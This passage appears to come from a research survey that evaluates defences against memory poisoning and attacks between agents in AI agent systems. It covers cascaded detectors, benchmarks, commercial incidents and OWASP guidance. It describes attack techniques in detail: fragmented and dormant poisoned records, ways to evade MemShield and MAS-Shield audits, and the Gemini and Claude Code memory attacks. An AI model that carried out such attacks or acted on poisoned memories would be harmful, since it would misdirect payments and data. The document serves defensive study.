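where *c*₁ is the cost of the cheap check, *c*₂ is the cost of the expensive one, and *r* is the share of cases that reach it. If the cheap check takes 1.5 ms, the expensive one takes 2 seconds and 5% of cases need both, the average is 101.5 ms. The 26 checks then take about 2.6 seconds on average instead of 52.

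Some waits are longer than the average. If each case independently has a 5% chance of reaching the slow check, 74% of runs will need it at least once.

The time saved also depends on what the quick check is allowed to decide. If it can only block obvious attacks and must pass everything else on, it will save little, because most cases in a normal system are legitimate. It could save more by approving obviously safe cases and passing on only the rest.

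### MemShield: looking for coordinated notes

Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, present a cascade for retrieved memories. It looks for coordinated poisoning, where at least two of the entries retrieved for a question are false and come from the same campaign. The first tier ignores the text and calculates three numbers from the entries' records:

- **Burst:** the share of pairs written close together in time.
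- **Writer overlap:** 1 minus the number of different writers divided by the number of entries.
- **Context overlap:** the largest share of entries with the same context tag, such as a session name.

In one example, a user asks whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich, which contains meat. The agent retrieves four entries. Three wrongly answer yes, and one writer saved all three within four seconds in the same session. The fourth is a genuine definition from a wiki. Three of the six pairs of entries were saved close together, so burst, the share of such pairs, is 0.5. There are two writers for four entries, so writer overlap is also 0.5, and context overlap is 0.75. A formula with learned weights combines these values into a score of 0.91, which is above the threshold of 0.78, so MemShield flags the set without calling a model.

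If the first tier doesn't flag a set, a model judges each entry separately, and MemShield takes the highest probability of "malicious" as the score for the set. It chooses the judge's threshold with split-conformal calibration, which means scoring a sample of clean sets and placing the threshold so that few of them exceed it. With a target of 5% and 30 clean sets, the guarantee is

false-positive rate ≤ 0.05 + 1/31 ≈ 8.2%

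This holds on average if future clean sets resemble the sample.

Deshmukh and colleagues tested 48 combinations of models, search methods and datasets. The table shows the share of poisoned sets detected, and MemShield's false positives on clean sets.

| Model | Judge alone | First tier alone | MemShield | False positives, MemShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 31% | 99% | 99% | 12.2% |
| Llama 8B | 64% | 99% | 99% | 10.6% |
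| Qwen 7B | 56% | 99% | 99% | 9.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 99% | 99% | 6.4% |

Mistral gave many clean entries a "malicious" probability close to 1, so calibration raised its threshold to 1 and Mistral could no longer flag anything. Calibration at least reveals this failure before an attack. In these tests, the first tier provided almost all the detection, and adding the judge didn't visibly improve it.

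Deshmukh and Das describe the results in the *MemShield* abstract as within the 8.2% bound, but the average false-positive rate in the workshop presentation is 9.6%. The bound covers only the judge, and the first tier adds more false positives. At 9.6% per memory read, only about 30% of clean tasks with 12 independent reads would avoid a false alarm.

The reduction in judge calls also depends heavily on the share of test sets that are poisoned. Deshmukh and colleagues report 67.8% fewer calls than with a judge that reads every entry, but two-thirds of their test sets were poisoned, and the published algorithm sends every unflagged set to the judge, including the clean ones. If the first tier flags 99% of poisoned sets and 5% of clean ones, the expected reduction in their test is 67.7%. If only 1% of sets were poisoned, it would be about 6%, mostly from clean sets flagged by mistake.

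Ordinary agent memory could make the false positives worse. If one research agent writes all of a company's notes, writer overlap is 0.75 for every set of four notes, higher than in the sandwich attack. An agent that saves several notes after reading a long contract would also produce a burst of notes with a shared context.

### MAS-Shield: checking the most connected agents

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MAS-Shield*, use a cascade for messages between agents, in which the cheap stages can only approve a message or pass it on:

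1. Code scores each agent by how many others it communicates with, how often it lies on the shortest path between others, and how close it is to the rest. The system audits the top 30%.
2. Three small models, called sentries, read each audited output. If all three pass it, the system accepts it and doesn't check the agents that contributed to it.
3. If any sentry objects, a panel of larger models takes a majority vote.
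4. If the system finds an error, it works backwards through the incoming messages to find the source.

With a share τ of agents audited, three sentries, *N* large auditors and a share η of outputs escalated, the expected cost per agent output is roughly

τ(3*c*ₛ + η*Nc*ₐ)

where *c*ₛ is the cost of a sentry's verdict and *c*ₐ is the cost of a large auditor's. This leaves out the work of tracing errors back. Suppose a large auditor costs 20 times as much as a sentry, the panel has six auditors, and 10% of audited outputs reach it. Auditing 30% of agents then costs 4.5 sentry verdicts per output, compared with 120 if the panel read everything. These prices are only illustrative, but they show why the escalation rate matters. Requiring all three sentries to agree pushes that rate up. If each sentry independently objects to 5% of sound outputs, at least one will object to about 14% of them.

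The main tests had six workers, one of them malicious, answering benchmark questions. The attacks lowered accuracy by an average of 21.4 percentage points, and MAS-Shield recovered 19.8 of those points. Wang and colleagues report over 70% less delay than existing defences. That figure compares MAS-Shield with other auditing methods, not with an unprotected system.

MAS-Shield's choice of which agents to audit worked better than random choice when some agents were better connected than others. In a star-shaped network, where agents communicate through a central one, accuracy on common-sense questions was 90.8% with MAS-Shield, 91.1% with every agent audited, and 85.7% with randomly chosen agents audited. When every agent communicated with every other, random choice did just as well as MAS-Shield.

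Cheaper, smaller sentries gave less protection. On maths problems in a chain of agents, accuracy under attack was 55.7% without a defence, 74.1% with 4-billion-parameter sentries and 81.5% with 14-billion-parameter sentries. The last figure is almost the same as the accuracy without an attack.

### What an attacker gains by looking ordinary

An attacker can try to evade MemShield by using several accounts, spreading the writes over several days and varying the context tags. Using several accounts reduced detection to 73%, and spreading out the writes reduced it to 87%. Combining all three tactics reduced it to 47%. Deshmukh and colleagues say that the combined attack is outside MemShield's scope because the entries no longer look coordinated. But the agent would still read several false notes that agree with each other.

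The original Halden fraud needs no disguise at all. It used a single note, and MemShield's first tier needs at least two related ones.

An attacker gains even more from evading a first check that can approve. Let *d*₁ be the share of attacks that a blocking first check catches, *e* the share that an approving first check escalates, and *d*₂ the share of the remaining attacks that the expensive check catches. Then

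share caught, first check can only block = *d*₁ + (1 − *d*₁)*d*₂

share caught, first check can only approve = *e* × *d*₂

If the first check can only block messages, the more resource-intensive second check can still catch an attack that gets through, but if the first check can approve messages, an attack it approves never reaches the second. For example, a panel that catches 95% of the attacks it reviews would catch only 19% of all attacks if the sentries escalated one in five.

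An attacker can also target an agent that MAS-Shield doesn't audit. A payment agent at the end of a chain has few connections, so it would score low. The traceback moves towards the start of the chain, so it wouldn't reach the payment agent either. A company should therefore always check agents that can take consequential actions, even if they have few connections.

Quick approvals are safer when they are based on evidence that the attacker can't change. TMA-NM can be seen as this kind of cascade, with a person as the slow check. Making a web page look more ordinary doesn't change its origin label, so it doesn't help the attacker avoid that person's review.

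### Four ways to lose useful work

A single utility score can hide very different problems. False blocks, such as MemShield's false alarms and the model judge's refusals on CAMEL, are the most visible because someone can count the refusals.

Discarded context is harder to notice because the agent still answers, but without information it should have had. If a system responded to the sandwich attack by dropping the whole retrieved set, it would also lose the genuine definition. SENTINEL caused a similar loss when it removed true records of safety checks, and SMSR's random draws can leave out a useful memory. A count of refusals won't show this loss, so a developer has to compare answers with and without the defence.

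Extra confirmations take up people's time even when every task finishes. Louck varied how many trusted parties must confirm an outside value before TMA-NM acts on it. When two parties could confirm a value, requiring two confirmations let every legitimate action proceed automatically, while requiring three sent all of them to the user. None of the 18 attacks succeeded, even when only one confirmation was required. The test therefore shows the extra work a stricter rule creates but not its benefit, which would appear only if an attacker controlled one of the trusted parties.

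Finally, the system may abandon a task, even after a correct block. If it rightly refuses account 4417 but never looks up the real account, Halden still doesn't get paid. Signed manifests often led to abandoned tasks when the agents couldn't correct a bad decision. Retrying can get the task done but adds model calls. In Ouyang and Hou's banking test, the agent that kept retrying had about five calls refused per task. If each refused call followed a 1.2-second model call, the agent would spend about six seconds per task on refused attempts.

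One mistake can cause several of these losses, so adding the rates would count some tasks more than once. It is clearer to report how many legitimate tasks finished correctly without help, how many needed a person, how many gave a worse answer and how many never finished.

### Which checks can run at the same time

Checks that don't depend on each other's results can run in parallel. For example, a system can verify the signatures on eight retrieved notes at once, or send a message to three sentries at the same time. The total delay is then the time taken by the slowest check, but the checks still use the same number of tokens.

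In the month-end task, suppose the 12 memory reads happen together at the start, the 10 handoffs follow one after another, and the 4 payments are independent. The 26 checks can then run in 12 rounds. With a judge that takes two seconds per check, that is 24 seconds, compared with 52 seconds if the checks run one at a time. Running checks in parallel doesn't reduce false blocks, so if each check has a 2% chance of a false block, only 59% of clean runs would finish uninterrupted.

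MIRROR's receiver can also end a five-route vote early, once three hashes agree, because the last two can't change the result. Only two routes carry a hash without the message, so at least one of the three matching hashes must have arrived with the full message.

A check on a new memory can often wait until after the agent has answered the employee. The system can keep the Halden note in quarantine until a slow judge has checked it. An agent can also prepare a payment form while other checks are running, because nobody loses money if the agent discards the form.

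The check on the payment itself must finish before the money leaves, and it must cover the final account number and amount. If the agent changes either while the check is running, the system must restart the check. PoEM's search for a completed safety step must also finish before the agent skips the step, and any employee confirmation the gate requires must arrive before the transfer.

The developer also has to decide what happens when a check takes too long. If the system pays anyway after a timeout, an attacker can get a bad payment through by slowing the checker down. If it refuses, the attacker can block legitimate payments the same way. Lun and colleagues point out that an attacker might be able to delay messages on a route without being able to read or change them. For a payment, waiting is usually safer, because the company can still pay late but may not recover money sent to the wrong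 account.

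## How well do the test results carry over to deployed systems?

Nearly all the published figures come from laboratory tests, usually run by the people who designed the defence, so these checks may perform differently against real attackers. Two benchmarks, MPBench and MemPoison, are useful because they test many kinds of attack against defences that other researchers proposed.

### The same attacks on two agents

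Dash and colleagues built MPBench to measure whether an agent stores hostile content and whether the stored entry then influences a later session. It contains 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless examples. The attacks use the four write channels described earlier: explicit instructions, standing policies, compaction and the creation of reusable procedures. Dash and colleagues trace them to nine weaknesses:

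- Two are in the model, which can't reliably separate instructions from data or tell which source a piece of text came from.
- Two are in the prompts, which give vague rules about what to save and don't tell the model to keep untrusted text out of summaries.
- Five are in the surrounding software. Nothing checks an entry before storage, all sources share one context, and an attacker can trigger compaction with a long text. Nothing inspects new procedures either, and an agent that refines its own procedures can build later versions around a harmful step.

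The tests covered six kinds of attack on two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, "used later" is the share of stored entries that influenced a later session.

| Attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: used later | HERMES: stored | HERMES: used later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to remember something | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Command that waits for the user to say "yes" | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
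| Claim repeated so that a summary keeps it | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| False fact that looks worth saving | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| Invented record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| Harmful step in a reusable procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58% | 62% |

Multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging the results gives a success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES. Both agents used the same model, so the difference comes from their design. HERMES saves to memory more freely and puts a snapshot of its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent calls a memory tool. An attack's success rate on one agent can therefore be a poor predictor of its success rate on another.

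The test may also have made some attacks too easy to resist. For email, Slack and web browsing, the hostile text was labeled as external data, and the agent had instructions to distrust such data. A deployed agent might not have those labels or instructions.

Dash and colleagues then tried four existing detectors for prompt injection, which is hostile text that tries to give a model new instructions.

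| Detector | Attacks with recognisable patterns caught | Attacks that look like ordinary content caught | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 52% | 18% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 29% | 11% | 53% |
| CommandSans | 68% | 28% | 45% |
| PromptArmor | 84% | 43% | 1% |

PromptArmor did best, but it still missed more than half of the attacks that looked like ordinary content. One such attack was a network guide with a false claim that users routinely re-enter their passwords on a certain website. Adapting PromptArmor didn't help. Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks raised its detection of such content to 47%, but the retrained version also flagged 5.3% of harmless inputs.

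### Harm that appears after storage

*MemPoison* contains 1,227 hand-checked cases in which the attacker's content arrives through the user's input, a tool result or a message from another agent. Tool results and messages from other agents corrupted the agent's behaviour more often than user input did.

The cases have three levels of difficulty. At the first level, a single record is openly harmful. At the second, the attacker spreads the harmful content over several records that look harmless on their own. For example, one note might say that Halden has two bank accounts, another that it prefers the newer one, and a third that the newer one ends in 4417. At the third level, a record, such as an instruction to copy the month-end report to an outside address, has no effect until a particular task comes up.

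The researchers tested ten models and counted how often the agent gave the answer the attacker wanted. These are the averages for some of the defences:

| Defence | Single record | Several fragments | Dormant record | Correct answers without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% | 94.4% |
| Consistency check before storage | 5% | 23% | 28% | 93.7% |
| Model judge before storage | 12% | 22% | 19% | 93.8% |
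| Memory sanitisation | 8% | 30% | 37% | 93.0% |
| Combined defence | 4% | 12% | 14% | 93.8% |

The combined defence validates entries before storage, filters out unusual ones and gives less weight to unreliable sources at retrieval. It did best, but about one in nine attacks still succeeded overall.

The researchers describe fragments and dormant records as structural blind spots of checks before storage, because the harm appears only later. To find the source of the harm, they removed the planted records and reran the task. When the checks let all the fragments through and the agent retrieved them together, the fragments caused the harmful answer in 83.6% of cases.

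The evidence that the model judge has a blind spot is stronger for attacks split into fragments than for dormant records. The judge prevented 73% of the single-record attacks that succeeded without it and 75% of the dormant ones, but only 57% of those that used fragments. More dormant attacks than single-record attacks got past the judge, mainly because more of them succeeded without it. A judge can find an instruction to copy a report to a stranger suspicious when it arrives, even if the instruction does nothing for weeks.

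### Attacks the designers didn't choose

Defences that judge text have often done worse when someone else designed the attack. Rahman and Kim's rewording defeated SENTINEL, and A-MemGuard failed completely in one outside test. However, *MemPoison* includes versions of two filters that Sunil and colleagues proposed, and these cut the average attack success rate from 63% to 31% and 27%.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* notes that defence research has concentrated on attacks like AgentPoison and MINJA, which leaves many others untested. *MemForm* includes some that are very hard to catch by checking entries individually. In one, the clean and poisoned memories come from the same experiences, consolidated in a different order. In another, the attack changes which experiences the agent keeps. A signature check or text filter might find nothing wrong with any of the entries. *MemSecBench* (2026)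 extends testing by following 310 cases from storage through a later task to an attempt at removal.

The results for PoEM, PCM and TMA-NM all come from the defences' own designers. Rewording an attack shouldn't be enough to defeat these defences, so an outside tester would probably learn more by checking whether their assumptions hold, for example by looking for a tool that returns untrusted data under a trusted label.

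### What zero successes can establish

Many of the most impressive results are zeros, and some come from very few trials. If none of *n* attacks succeeds, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the range of plausible rates, is

upper limit = 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84)

For 20 attacks, this is 3.84/23.84, or about 16%. If the true success rate were 16%, about 3% of tests with 20 attacks would still have no successes.

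| Test in which no attack succeeded | Attacks | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| MemLineage on AgentDojo banking tasks | 6 | 39% |
| MemLineage with gpt-5.3-codex | 20 | 16% |
| TMA-NM connected to Mem0 | 96 | 3.8% |
| PoEM against reworded forgeries, each model | 300 | 1.3% |
| TMA-NM in its larger test | 4,032 | 0.1% |

A tester would need to run 381 attacks without a success to bring the limit below 1%. This calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that future attacks resemble the tested ones. The 96 trials with Mem0 repeated two scenarios, so they provide less information than 96 different attacks would. *MemPoison* has a milder form of this problem because it builds all 1,227 cases from 100 basic situations.

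The number of trials matters less for a signature check or an action gate, because ordinary code gives the same result every time for the same input. The main uncertainty is whether a company keeps the key secret and sends every payment through the gate, which a laboratory test can't establish.

### Scripts, templates and rebuilt defences

A test's design can determine much of its result. Tests with scripted agents, like Ouyang and Hou's, can't measure how often a real agent would fall for an attack. Invented tasks are also better defined than office work. Chen and colleagues' requests had known correct answers, whereas a real request may be vague or contradict itself.

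Fixed attack templates are also a problem because researchers can fit a defence to them, as happened with SENTINEL and, in part, with Chen and colleagues' gate. An attacker who sees a refusal can try different wording.

Researchers also often rebuild a rival's defence instead of running the original, as Louck did when comparing TMA-NM with lineage systems. Implementation details can greatly affect the results. *MemPoison* first tested a standard perplexity filter. Attacks still succeeded 59% of the time, and accuracy without an attack fell to 61%. With a version adapted to the benchmark, attacks succeeded 30% of the time and accuracy without an attack rose to 93%. Testing only the standard version would have made perplexity filtering look almost worthless.

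### Older models

Many of the tests used models that were no longer current by December 2026. Rahman and Kim's three models all date from 2024, and Dash and colleagues used only GPT-OSS-120B. *MemPoison* included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but neither was among the strongest models available by then.

It's hard to predict whether newer models would do better. Without a defence, attacks in *MemPoison* succeeded 55% of the time on GPT-4o and 67% on GPT-5, the highest rate of the ten models. But in Zhu and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 5 never requested an action with an invalid proof of authorisation. A developer who changes models should therefore repeat any test of a model-based checker. They should also measure utility again, because a new model may react differently when a gate refuses an action.

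### Incidents in commercial assistants

Researchers have shown that memory poisoning works on commercial products. *Memory poisoning in AI agents* (Schneider, 2026) describes an attack on Google's Gemini by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Gemini had a safeguard against saving memories when an untrusted document told it to. Rehberger got around this with a document that told Gemini to save a false memory later, when the user typed a word such as "yes", and Gemini treated the user's reply as permission. Google rated the impact as low because the user has to type the trigger word, but Schneider objects that such words appear in nearly every conversation. MPBench includes the same kind of attack, so at least that part of the benchmark resembles something that has worked on a real product.

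Cisco researchers found a different route into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One of them describes the attack, called MemoryTrap, in *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), published by OWASP, a non-profit that issues guidance on software security. A developer copied a code project and approved the installation of packages it needed. Hostile content then reached Claude Code's memory and global settings, where it could affect other projects and survive a restart. After Cisco reported the problem, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. HERMES kept its memory in the system prompt when Dash and colleagues tested it, which helps explain its high rates.

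MemoryTrap also shows why the location of a check matters. If an installed package can write directly to the memory file, a filter on what the model saves won't detect the change. A signature check at retrieval could detect it, as long as the package can't use the signing key.

OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports that the security company Varonis found that a specially written link could make Copilot run a prompt without the user's consent, take data from connected applications and poison its memory. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2026.

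Researchers demonstrated the attack in all three cases. The best evidence of what people attempt outside the laboratory is still Microsoft's collection of 50 promotional prompts. They all came from real businesses, and ready-made software for adding buttons with such prompts to a website is freely available. However, the collection may give a narrow picture, because all the prompts contained phrases such as "remember" or "trusted source", and Microsoft's published search queries look for the same kind of phrase. A similar search would miss a plain false statement about a supplier's bank account.

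Microsoft says that Copilot filters known attack patterns, separates the user's instructions from outside content and lets users view or delete their memories. It also says that several previously reported attacks no longer worked, but it gives no success rates from before and after the changes. None of the disclosures, including Microsoft's, measures how often a false memory changes what a deployed assistant does, how many people this has harmed or how much the controls have helped.

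Companies could begin to measure this by keeping better records. OWASP's *2. Input threats* suggests logging the source, writer, time and content hash of each memory write. With such a log, a company could sample stored entries, check them and trace the false ones to their sources.

### Signed messages in practice

The sources on signed messages also mostly give advice or describe specifications. Red Hat (2025) explained that A2A handled an agent's identity in the web connection, not inside the messages. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages* recommends signing each message because connection-level encryption stops protecting a message once it reaches a queue. The Cloud Security Alliance describes how AP2 uses signed authorisations for payments. None of these sources reports how many deployed systems sign their messages.

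GoDaddy has put a related proposal, OWASP's naming service for agents, into production, according to *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). This shows that at least one company found the proposal practical, but not that GoDaddy signs every handoff or has stopped any attacks.

### What OWASP asks for

OWASP's list of the ten main risks for agents includes memory and context poisoning, numbered ASI06, and insecure communication between agents, numbered ASI07. Each has nine guidelines. Velida, in *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, works through those for memory, which tell developers to:

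- encrypt stored data and limit who can access it
- scan new entries with both rules and AI before saving them
- keep different users' sessions and different subjects apart
- accept only authenticated, curated sources and delete data when it is no longer needed
- record where entries came from and watch for suspicious changes
- stop an agent's own output from automatically entering trusted memory

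The last guideline would have kept the research agent's Halden note out of trusted memory. But many memory systems work by saving the agent's own summaries, so a developer would probably need to store untrusted notes separately rather than ban them completely.

Under the guidelines for messages, each agent should have its own credentials and verify the identity of the agent it is talking to. As Velida explains in *Preventing Insecure Inter-Agent Communication in AI Agents*, the guidelines also call for signed messages, single-use numbers and timestamps to guard against replays, and a ban on outdated protocols. Another guideline is to compare the intended task with the message to detect changed goals. Chen and colleagues' signed manifest is one way to do this, but their tests show that it is hard to extract the intended task correctly.

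These guidelines are expert advice. OWASP describes the list as peer-reviewed and says more than 100 experts contributed, which is a good reason to take the risks seriously. But expert agreement doesn't show how many attacks a control would stop. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say the risks on the list are not theoretical and cite the Gemini attack as an example of memory poisoning, but they name no incident involving communication between agents.

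Developers may also know the published guidelines without following them. Velida applied the memory guidelines to a personal health project and found that it still saved messages without scanning them and kept conversations indefinitely. One hobby project provides little evidence about what companies do.

### Agent Memory Guard

OWASP also offers free software called Agent Memory Guard, which checks every read and write between an agent and its memory. It looks for known injection phrases, passwords and personal data, changes to protected fields, unusually large entries and rapid changes. It also compares the hashes of fields that should never change with saved copies. The software then follows a policy file to allow an entry, remove the sensitive part, quarantine the entry or block it. It can also restore an earlier snapshot.

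Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* reports a test with 40 attacks and 15 harmless entries. The software caught 37 attacks (92.5%) and flagged none of the harmless entries. Its median delay was 59 microseconds. Because the samples are small, the 95% Wilson interval for detection runs from 80% to 97%, and the false-positive rate could be as high as 20%.

Two of the three missed attacks contained access keys slightly longer than the detector expected. The third was a large entry just below the size limit. The project's leader, Vaishnavi Gudur, acknowledges that encoding or splitting a secret could also hide it from the detector. At the time of the report, the project had not yet tested against attackers who know the published rules, but it plans to.

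The test covered injection phrases, sensitive data, protected fields and entry size, but not plausible false statements like the Halden note. The software could protect better against such statements if the company stored each supplier's account number in a protected field. It would then block a change to account 4417 whatever the wording, but it would also block a genuine change of bank until someone authorised it.
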